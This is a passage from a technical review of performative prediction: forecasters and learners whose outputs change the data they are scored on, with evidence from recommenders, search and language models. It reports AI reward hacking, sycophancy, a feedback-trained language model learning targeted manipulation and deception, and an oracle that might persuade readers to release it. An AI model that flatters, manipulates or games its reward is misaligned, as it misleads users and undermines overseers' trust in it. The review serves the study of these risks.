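The comparison must cover at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. Izzo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the loss θz, where z has mean a₀ + a₁θ and θ lies between −1 and 1. If a₀ = 0.5 and a₁ = 1, the performative risk is θ² + θ/2. Full retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Repeated gradient descent settles at θ = −0.5, where ∇₁ = θ + 0.5 is zero and the risk is 0. Performative gradient descent also uses ∇₂, which equals θ and is therefore −0.5 at that point, so it continues to the optimum at θ = −0.25, where the risk is −0.0625.

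In the prisoner's dilemma test, the unknown parameter is the share of previous moves that were cooperative. If the policy changes from q = 0.5 to q = 0.4, this share also falls by 0.1, so the method estimates a rate of 1. Then ∇₁ is ½ and ∇₂ is −1, so the loss falls as q rises and the agent moves to full cooperation. The agent therefore fails the test, although it is working as its designers intended.

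The same method would probably pass the first test, because ∇₂ is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it doesn't exist. Izzo and colleagues assume instead that the distribution changes smoothly with the model. For a learner that starts near zero, the data don't change, so it settles at (0, 0). If two recent models lay on opposite sides of 0.5, the estimated rate would be enormous, and the outcome would depend on the step size. The first test therefore cannot distinguish a learner that ignores steering from one that looks for it by following slopes. Making the variance fall gradually as ŷ₂ rises would fix this.

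### Selection and swapping

Population-based training (PBT) does not need a slope. It compares learners, each on the data it has shaped, so the comparison is between entries on the diagonal of the table above. A gradient step on the current data instead compares entries within a row. PBT is therefore a crude version of the search for performative optima by deploying altered models, although its users may only want a better learning rate.

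PBT can favour steering even though it ranks learners on a single step. One-step losses are noisy, but if one learner has settled on (0, 0.5⁺) and another on (0, 0) in the first test with σ² = 1, each in its own copy of the environment, the steering learner has the lower loss with probability e^(−1/16)/√2, or about 66 percent. Over many rounds of selection in a large population, that is a considerable advantage.

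The comparison is less exact just after PBT copies a learner, because the copy inherits data that another learner shaped. A new defector can then earn ½ from its predecessor's cooperation, and this reward doesn't reflect the policy's performative risk.

The same kind of calculation applies to the control experiment that replaced PBT with an outer loop maximising the sum of the last T rewards. If a policy stays fixed for T steps, its first reward depends on an inherited move and the other T − 1 depend on its own. Raising q by a small amount changes the sum by (T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1 times that amount. The change is negative for T = 1, zero for T = 2 and positive for longer intervals. Krueger and colleagues saw cooperation only when T was above 1. This agrees with the calculation, except that the calculation predicts a tie at T = 2.

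Under context swapping, learner i works in an environment that learner j has just left, so its score is Risk(θᵢ, D(θⱼ)), usually an off-diagonal entry (i ≠ j). If all learners inherit equally good environments on average, steering no longer affects the ranking, and selection favours the model that does best on the data it is given. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector then scores ½ more than a cooperator.

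That condition can fail. Because the learners rotate in a fixed order, each one always takes over from the same neighbour. Suppose ten learners form a ring, with five cooperators in a row followed by five defectors. Four cooperators inherit cooperation and earn 0, while the fifth inherits defection and earns −1, an average of −0.2. Four defectors earn −½ and one earns ½, an average of −0.3. The cooperators do better because most of them inherit from other cooperators. If cooperators and defectors alternated around the ring, every cooperator would earn −1 and every defector ½. Clusters could explain the cooperation that survived swapping in populations of ten, but nobody appears to have checked how those learners were arranged.

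### Low regret leads to the stable point

A theorem from 2026 covers a much wider range of algorithms. It concerns online learning, in which a learner chooses a model θₜ at each step and then sees a loss function ℓₜ, which may depend on the choice it has just made. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ).

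Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. Standard gradient descent with shrinking step sizes achieves this for convex losses.

Farina and Perdomo prove that any deterministic algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability if the loss is bounded. The stable object is a mixture, a random choice among all the models the algorithm has used. On the data this mixture produces, no single model has an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than the average regret.

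The proof compares the learner with any fixed model θ*. At step t, the learner chooses θₜ before the data point zₜ is drawn from D(θₜ), so the difference between the two models' losses on zₜ equals its expected value on D(θₜ) plus noise with mean zero. Summed over the steps, the noise is zero in expectation, which leaves the difference in losses on the observed data. That difference is bounded by the definition of regret.

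The argument doesn't depend on the shape of D, so it holds even when D is discontinuous and the data react strongly. It relies on mixtures of models because a single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game once reactions exceed the old threshold. In the forecasting example that cycles between 0 and 1, a forecaster who retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round issues the forecasts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. These approach ½, which is also the optimum in that problem.

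In the prisoner's dilemma test, each reward depends on the previous move, so the test requires Farina and Perdomo's more general version of the theorem, in which the data may depend on earlier models. If the sequence of previous moves is held fixed, the best single policy in hindsight is to always defect. Each cooperation therefore adds exactly ½ to regret, and its benefit on the next step doesn't reduce regret, because the comparison gives that benefit to both policies. An agent that always cooperates has a regret of T/2 even though it earns the most it can, while an agent that always defects has no regret but earns −½ per step.

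In this test, average regret is half the rate of cooperation, so if an algorithm has sublinear regret, the share of steps on which it cooperates must shrink toward zero. The failed Q-learning runs cooperated on 86 percent of steps, which gave them an average regret of about 0.43 per step. They do not contradict the theorem, because that version of Q-learning does not meet the theorem's condition. In the first test, each steering prediction similarly adds about 0.25 to regret, although the normally distributed targets would need a cut-off to keep the loss bounded.

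A low-regret guarantee would therefore be useful evidence that an algorithm hides the incentive in tests like these, but only if the guarantee covers the whole training procedure. PBT can wrap an outer loop around learners that each follow the immediate gradient, and the combination still learns to cooperate.

### Goal or failure

The two lines of research use this result for nearly opposite purposes. Izzo and colleagues write that a focus on stable points "misses the primary objective of model training", which they take to be minimising performative loss. Miller and colleagues want learners to anticipate how people will react, and they criticise methods that "myopically retrain until convergence". Krueger and colleagues use their tests to check that an agent is myopic, so an agent fails if it anticipates how its behaviour will affect later data.

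Some researchers in performative prediction do not regard the optimum as the goal. Farina and Perdomo value stability because it prevents runaway cycles of retraining, though they also ask when stable models are optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with a firm's power over its users. They define performative power as the largest average change in participants' data that a firm can cause by choosing among a set of actions. Under suitable conditions, this power limits how much the optimal model can gain over one fitted to current data, so a firm with no such power cannot improve on the fitted model by steering its users. They also report that in the usual model of strategic applicants, the optimal decision rules place an especially heavy burden on the people being judged.

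The disagreement is mostly about what the loss function represents. If a bank's loss includes everything the bank cares about, including how its decisions affect borrowers, lower performative risk is better by definition, and a learner that ignores steering misses a chance to reduce it. If the loss measures only accuracy, it doesn't specify which population the designer wanted predictions about. Krueger and colleagues assume the second case, which seems more realistic for a recommender that learns from clicks.

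### Where the translation stops working

The translation is exact for these tests because their memory lasts one step. The simulated news site has a longer memory and no fixed distribution map, so the two definitions of a good model don't apply to it directly. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends performative gradient descent to populations that adapt slowly from their previous state. The method still aims to minimize long-run loss, so in a recommender it would optimize for the slow changes in readers that Krueger and colleagues want a learner to ignore.

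Performative risk also leaves out what happens before the data settle. A cooperative agent that begins to defect earns ½ on its first defection and −½ on each later one, but its performative risk reflects only the later payoff. Over a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to cooperate until the last step and then defect, which no single value of q can express. Selection over short rounds is sensitive to such temporary gains.

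The owners of the news site wanted good predictions about their existing readers, that is, a low Risk(θ, D₀), where D₀ is the distribution before the recommender changed it. The model that minimises this risk may be neither stable nor optimal. For the biased coins, this model is θ = 0.2 if D₀ describes coins that no forecast has influenced, whereas the stable model is θ = 0.25. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's proposal to score recommendations against readers' original interests is closer to this aim than to stability. In both incentive tests, the best model for the original data is also the stable one, so passing does not show which one a learner would choose when they differ.

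Stable points can be harmful. In Miller and colleagues' example, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, even though it follows no incentive to change the data. A recommender could narrow its readers' interests in the same way. It shows sport because readers click on sport, they come to like sport more, and the retrained model keeps showing it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive is hidden. A learner could pass both of their tests and still, in a real deployment, settle on a model that has greatly changed its users.

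## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy when forecasts affect events

Suppose a newspaper pays an expert for accurate forecasts, and readers' reactions to a forecast change the chance of the event. Both lines of research apply most directly to this case, because the expert's only action is to report a probability. A forecast is performatively stable if it matches the event's probability after readers react, and performatively optimal if it has the best expected score. A newspaper that wants honest forecasts faces the problem that Krueger and colleagues described, because its payments also reward the expert for making the event easier to predict.

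### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule sets the forecaster's reward from the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, with lower scores being better. If an event has chance q and the forecaster reports p, the expected error is the noise, q(1 − q), plus (p − q)². If q is fixed, the forecaster therefore does best by reporting p = q. For an event with a 70 percent chance, an honest forecast has an expected error of 0.21, while a forecast of 90 percent has an expected error of 0.25. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper, and developers train language models with a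 version of it.

This argument fails if q depends on p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper that the forecaster could not influence the event.

### A forecast that raises its own chances

Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. A forecast is self-consistent if p = f(p), and the only such forecast here is p = 0.6. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

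For any forecast, the expected error is

f(1 − f) + (p − f)² = f(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The error falls steadily as p rises, so the best-scoring forecast is 1. Its expected error is 0.20, although the event then has only a 0.8 chance of happening.

A forecaster can get a better expected score by reporting a slightly dishonest forecast. Raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.62 raises the event's chance from 0.60 to 0.61. This lowers the noise from 0.24 to 0.2379, while missing the true chance by one percentage point adds only 0.0001. A comment on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster gains points both for being accurate and for making the outcome more predictable. The comment also suggests that people may be overconfident for the same reason, if confidence makes them more likely to succeed.

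### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem for any finite number of outcomes. They assumed that the forecaster knows f and maximises the expected score, while whoever chooses the scoring rule does not know f. They took the definitions of stability and optimality from Perdomo and colleagues, and one of their bounds resembles the earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. Perdomo and colleagues took the loss as given, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues asked which scoring rule would produce honest forecasts.

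Let f map each forecast to the outcome probabilities that result from it, and call a forecast self-consistent if it matches those probabilities. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some f for which a forecaster can score higher in expectation by giving a forecast that isn't self-consistent. This is true even if f has exactly one self-consistent forecast and any change in the forecast changes the outcome probabilities by a smaller amount. The proof starts with a world in which the outcome probabilities always match the forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of its probabilities, so for any forecast short of certainty, some other forecast scores higher. The proof then moves all the outcome probabilities slightly towards the first forecast, which makes it the only self-consistent one. Expected scores barely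 change, so the other forecast still scores higher.

Such failures are typical. With two outcomes and squared error, the slope of the expected error is

f′(p)(1 − 2p) + 2(p − f(p)).

At a self-consistent forecast, the second term is zero. The first term is zero only if p = ½ or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event. Otherwise, the forecaster can improve the score by moving away from the self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if f comes from a sufficiently smooth random distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both self-consistent and optimal.

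They also limit the inaccuracy. If the chance changes by at most L per unit change in the forecast, their bound for squared error with two outcomes reduces to

|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |p − ½|.

The error is therefore at most L/2, or 25 percentage points when L = 0.5, compared with 20 points in the example. In their simulations with two outcomes, the largest errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reactions and obtained results for 948; the rest took too long to compute. In those 948, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the distribution it produced was 0.10.

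A different scoring rule can reduce the error. One suitable rule has the score

e^(50p) · (y − p + 0.02),

where higher is better. It is strictly proper, and the table compares it with the other two rules for f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

| Scoring rule | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that rules of this kind can make the error as small as desired when there are two outcomes and L is known. But the stakes become extremely uneven. The exponential rule above penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained on this rule might learn to forecast well only at high probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that any rule with a similarly tight guarantee must have very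 uneven stakes.

With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the guaranteed error arbitrarily small. Perdomo and colleagues could shrink their distance bound by adding a penalty to the loss, but a penalty does not help here because the penalised rule would reward dishonest reports even about events that forecasts cannot affect.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

AI safety researchers came to this problem through proposals for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still affect the world. The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that judging an oracle by its accuracy gives it a reason to make the world more predictable.

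Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered a more extreme danger, that an answer could persuade its readers to release the oracle from its restrictions. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle's best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

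They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

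This error can be useful when people ask which disasters to expect, because they want warnings that they can make false by acting on them, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. The design in that paper hides answers only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can still read them. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes no one reads it describes the wrong world.

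The original design also has practical limits. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. In that case, the users also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate the effect of the second oracle's answer.

### Training that ignores the effect

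Another remedy is to train the forecaster on outcomes while treating their distribution as fixed during each update. With a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent, so this training can produce honest published forecasts. In the example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, retraining from a forecast of zero gives 0.3, 0.45, then 0.525, approaching 0.6.

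Ordinary gradient training ignores the forecast's effect on the event if it observes an outcome and then adjusts the forecast to fit it. But if training tries forecasts at random and records the average score for each, the scores reflect those effects, and training selects a forecast of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a search over learning algorithms could undo the protection by favouring those with the highest total score, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence once deployed.

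Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to exclude both gradients and selection as sources of this incentive. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset and prevent its deployed outputs, and the consequences of those outputs, from affecting its training or the choice of later predictors. The restriction on choosing later predictors is hard to meet, since a company that kept whichever version worked best for its customers would violate it. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce.

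### Forecasting what each action would lead to

People often affect an event through a decision that the forecaster can name. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above one half. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and an outbreak always occurs without it, so any single probability the forecaster reports is wrong. The forecaster can instead report a chance of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does, provided that they affect infections only through that decision.

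Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because people see the outcome of only the action they choose. Hudson recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action gives a good result half the time and another a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, with natural logarithms, an honest expert has an expected score of −0.69. The expert can get the decision-maker to choose the worse action by claiming that the better one succeeds only 20 percent of the time. This raises the expert's expected score to −0.56, because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

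Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other, giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable action, because this helps all the forecasters equally. If the decision-maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each action, every equilibrium leads to the best action. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions, training on this objective improved forecasts across all actions, while ordinary training improved them mainly for the actions the models had steered the decision-maker towards.

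Other proposals change what the score measures. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. Boeken and colleagues would score the estimated difference between a forecast and the distribution it produces, which in the notation above means minimising (p − f(p))² without the noise term. If the same forecast produces two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has exactly this expected value. This estimate can't be computed for a one-off event such as an election, which has only one outcome.

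### Several self-consistent forecasts

Even a forecaster who reports only self-consistent forecasts may have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run are all self-consistent. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent, so an AI rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer a probably safe bank to a probably doomed one. If the AI is not limited to self-consistent forecasts, its best option is to forecast a run with certainty. This makes the chance of a run about 95 percent and gives an expected error of 0.054, whereas the best reassuring forecast has an error of about 0.078.

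The exponential rule favours the highest self-consistent probability, so the outcome it favours depends arbitrarily on how the question is worded. Asking for the chance of a run leads to a forecast near 90 percent, but so does asking for the chance that the bank avoids a run, and the second forecast means a run is unlikely. The difference-based score gives all three self-consistent forecasts a perfect score of zero.

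When retraining ignores the forecast's effect, the result depends on the initial forecast. Starting at 58 percent leads to 10 percent, and starting at 62 percent leads to 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting an AI choose the forecast that best serves some goal, but the result is still arbitrary and has serious consequences for the depositors.

An experiment with 201 people suggests that an arbitrary prediction can cause its own success. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two, its accuracy rose over the rounds because people took both boxes more often. In the usual version of this game, people who expect that prediction earn more by taking both boxes, so self-interest may explain part of the change.

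Heitzig proposes that an oracle report a range set by a fixed rule, leaving it no choice. Under certain conditions, one end of the range is the event's probability without any forecast, and the other is the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly correcting that number. If the bank had a 30 percent chance of a run without a forecast, and correction led to 10 percent, the oracle would report 10 to 30 percent. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast would give 10 to 90 percent, which treats them all equally but gives depositors very little information.

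Heitzig also reports that Bengio and colleagues would have a separate part of the system choose between self-consistent forecasts, using criteria that people write in advance and can audit. One possible criterion is the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, this would presumably select the 10 percent forecast, but someone would first have to specify what counts as harm.

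## Evidence from platforms and language models

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks change users' preferences, because predictable users are easier to supply with things they will click on. In the online forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) called this claim bold and surprising and asked what evidence there was for it.

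The claim has three parts: an algorithm's outputs change what people later do (shift), its score rises because of that change (gain), and training favoured those outputs because of that rise (pursuit). At the imaginary news site, there is a shift when mixed readers leave, and the resulting increase in accuracy is a gain. There is also pursuit if training settled on match reports because they drove mixed readers away. Researchers have good evidence of shift on real platforms and some evidence of gain, but so far their evidence of pursuit comes from simulations.

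### How far a platform can move people

Performative power measures shift. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where f is an action the firm could take, z(u) is person u's present behaviour, z_f(u) is what that person would do after the action, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. Suppose the news site counts how many sport articles each reader opens in a week. If its most influential front page would add four articles for each of the fifty mixed readers and none for the fifty sport followers, its performative power is 2.

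Whoever applies the definition of performative power chooses which people to consider and how to measure the distance their behavior moves. On a video platform, for example, the people could be viewers, who watch what the platform recommends, or creators, who might change the length of their videos to suit its ranking model. An investigator doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to achieve, or whether it succeeds. This makes the measure practical for regulators, but high performative power is therefore not evidence that the firm seeks to change people's behavior or gains from doing so.

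Low performative power does rule out a large gain. Let θ̂ be a model fitted to data from an earlier deployment, let θₒ be the performatively optimal model, and let L limit how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. Hardt and colleagues prove that

PR(θ̂) ≤ PR(θₒ) + 4LP.

Whichever available model the platform deploys, people's data move an average distance of at most P from where they are now, so the data from any two models differ by at most 2P. On the old data, the fitted model does at least as well as the optimal one. Each model's loss changes by at most 2LP between the old data and the data it produces, where L limits how much the loss can change per unit of distance. The fitted model's final loss can therefore exceed the optimal model's by at most 4LP. This also limits the incentive that worries Krueger and colleagues, whatever algorithm the platform uses for training.

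Competition can reduce performative power. In a simple model of two firms that offer equivalent services, Hardt and colleagues find that neither has any performative power at equilibrium. They also consider a market split evenly among firms that each account for their own influence. As the number of firms grows, the outcome approaches a performatively stable model, whereas colluding firms would choose the performatively optimal one. How much a firm gains from steering may therefore depend on the market as well as the algorithm.

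"Performative Power" uses the effect of an item's position on the screen to estimate a platform's performative power without access to the platform. A platform could swap the top two items for everyone, so the average effect of that swap is a lower bound on its power, provided that what one person sees does not affect what another does. The paper applies this method to an existing study of search advertising, in which the higher position brought an extra 0.0048 clicks per impression, 21 percent above the baseline.

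### The search experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, directly measured the effect of position in search results. Their question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes.

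The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly either left the page alone or changed it by swapping results or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. It did this in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. Over five months, it recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded unreliable records and each person's first four days, which left 45,625 clicks.

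| Change on Google | Clicks lost by the demoted result |
|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 44% |
| First result moved to third place | more than 50% |
| Second result moved to third place | 39% |
| First result moved to second place, with ads and shopping boxes added | 66% |

Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent. The figure for ads and boxes comes only from searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3 percent of the total. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a hypothetical shopping site to show what such effects could mean for another business. The site gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those visitors arrive while it ranks in the top two. If the site lost 53 percent of these top-two visitors after being demoted, its total traffic would fall by about 30 percent.

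Because the extension assigned arrangements at random, this is strong evidence of shift. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. However, the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches.

In every ranking, whichever result came first got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to performatively stable, at least among rankings that are the same for every user. A search engine that put the most-clicked result first would have had little reason to change any of them. But the rankings weren't equally good. Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were put there, so Google's ranking probably reflected relevance better. Miller and colleagues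 give a similar example, in which every model is stable.

The experiment provides little evidence about the slow changes in taste that Krueger and colleagues simulated. Its analysis assumes that rearranging one search does not affect how a person behaves in the next, and its researchers kept the changes mild partly to make that assumption plausible. They also did not test whether Google's algorithm gains from moving clicks, or whether training led it to do so.

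### Reading the effect from existing records

Experiments like this are rare, and a model's accuracy is a poor substitute for them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. One model predicts which patients will soon return after discharge, and its predictions turn out wrong if they prompt extra care that keeps those patients well. Another predicts death, and may seem right only because a high estimate led doctors to withdraw treatment. To judge either model, a hospital needs to know what would have happened after a different prediction.

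In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when ordinary records contain that information. They assume outcome performativity, so a prediction ŷ can change the outcome y but not the features x. They fit a second model that predicts y from x and ŷ.

The method fails if the deployed model always makes the same prediction from the same features. Suppose it predicts ŷ = 0.5x and the average outcome is 0.6x. Predictions could have no effect, or the average outcome could be 0.35x + 0.5ŷ, which also equals 0.6x under this model. More data from the deployed model would not help distinguish the two cases. If the hospital switched to a model that predicts ŷ = x, the average outcome would stay at 0.6x in the first case and rise to 0.85x in the second.

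The paper identifies three situations in which the records can suffice:

- The deployed model adds some randomness to its predictions, so similar people receive different ones.
- The model is more complicated than the real relation between features and outcomes, so its predictions vary in ways that the features' own effect does not.
- Predictions take only a few values, so they jump at a cut-off while the direct effect of the features changes smoothly.

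All three require the firm to have recorded its predictions along with the outcomes, so a platform that keeps only clicks may lack the information to measure its influence.

Even a good estimate for existing users may not apply to everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect the people in a sample, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, existing users of an app make its predictions come true while future users make them fail. The researchers prove limits on the resulting error, illustrate them with real data on assignments to job training, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

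### Recommenders with simulated users

To test for pursuit, researchers have to compare learners trained in different ways, which is much easier in a simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al. (2022) compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement.

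In the simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees and slowly adopt preferences that they expect future recommendations to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

Carroll and colleagues also scored the recommendations against the preferences users started with and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used similar baselines to select recommenders, whereas Carroll and colleagues added both scores to the training objective, which penalised the recommender for moving users far from either baseline.

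| Preferences used to score engagement | Short-term training | Long-term training | Long-term training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by about 31 percent and concentrated users' preferences in one region. The value of what users chose was slightly negative when measured by their original preferences. The penalty reversed this but lowered engagement by 30 percent from the level that long-term training had reached.

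All three parts of Russell's claim hold in this simulation. Preferences moved, engagement rose, and both effects were larger when training counted later rewards. However, short-term training also moved preferences in the same direction, so a shift towards predictable preferences does not by itself show that a recommender was optimizing for it.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system trained over the long term would act on its incentive to influence users. They made some preferences more predictable than others and gave users a tendency to adapt. Their result therefore shows that a system can act on this incentive under these conditions, but not how often real platforms meet them. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

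They designed their method so that a company could use it before deployment. A neural network uses past recommendations and choices to learn how preferences develop, then simulates how users would react to a new recommender. The network ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one. In one test, an unpenalised recommender that had trained on simulated users was scored by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The network estimated a score of 1.48, but the true score was −1.83. A company could not check the network's estimates this way for real users, because it never observes their preferences directly. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

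### Assistants trained on users' approval

Companies train language models on feedback from people, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the feedback comes from users, an assistant is in much the same position as a recommender that learns from clicks.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had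 felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, so it released the update.

The trial is some evidence of gain, since users seemed to like the new model, but it isn't evidence that the gain came from a shift in users. If people already enjoy agreement, a model can earn their approval by agreeing with them, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call learning. Steering would require the model's answers to change people so that they later gave higher ratings, and OpenAI's account includes no measurement of this.

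*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a larger test. The researchers trained an assistant to produce answers that would earn "Love" reactions, and randomly assigned real users to a baseline, moderately optimised or aggressively optimised version. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Reactions increased with the strength of optimisation. The most aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which the researchers regarded as reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Ending a conversation changes the data because no more messages follow, but the test did not establish whether this caused the rise in reactions.

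Sycophancy by itself is also weak evidence of pursuit, because it has other possible causes. For example, it may come with a warmer tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested models trained to sound warmer. The training raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated a belief. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 models before and after feedback training, and reports that earlier studies disagree about whether sycophancy is present before that training.

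Flattery can also drive people away. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. An assistant's ratings could still rise if people who dislike flattery stop rating conversations, because the remaining ratings would come from people who like it. The news site's accuracy rose in the same way when mixed readers left. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

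A company can also train new models on the outputs of earlier ones. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, summarises OpenAI's explanation. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used these answers to fine-tune new models. This is auto-induced distributional shift in a deployed product, but nothing suggests that a model mentioned goblins to influence later models.

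### Models that learn to change their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of pursuit in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now several generations old, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they selected the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings and trained the model to answer more as it had in the highest-rated ones and less as it had in the lowest-rated ones. The model behaved almost entirely well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

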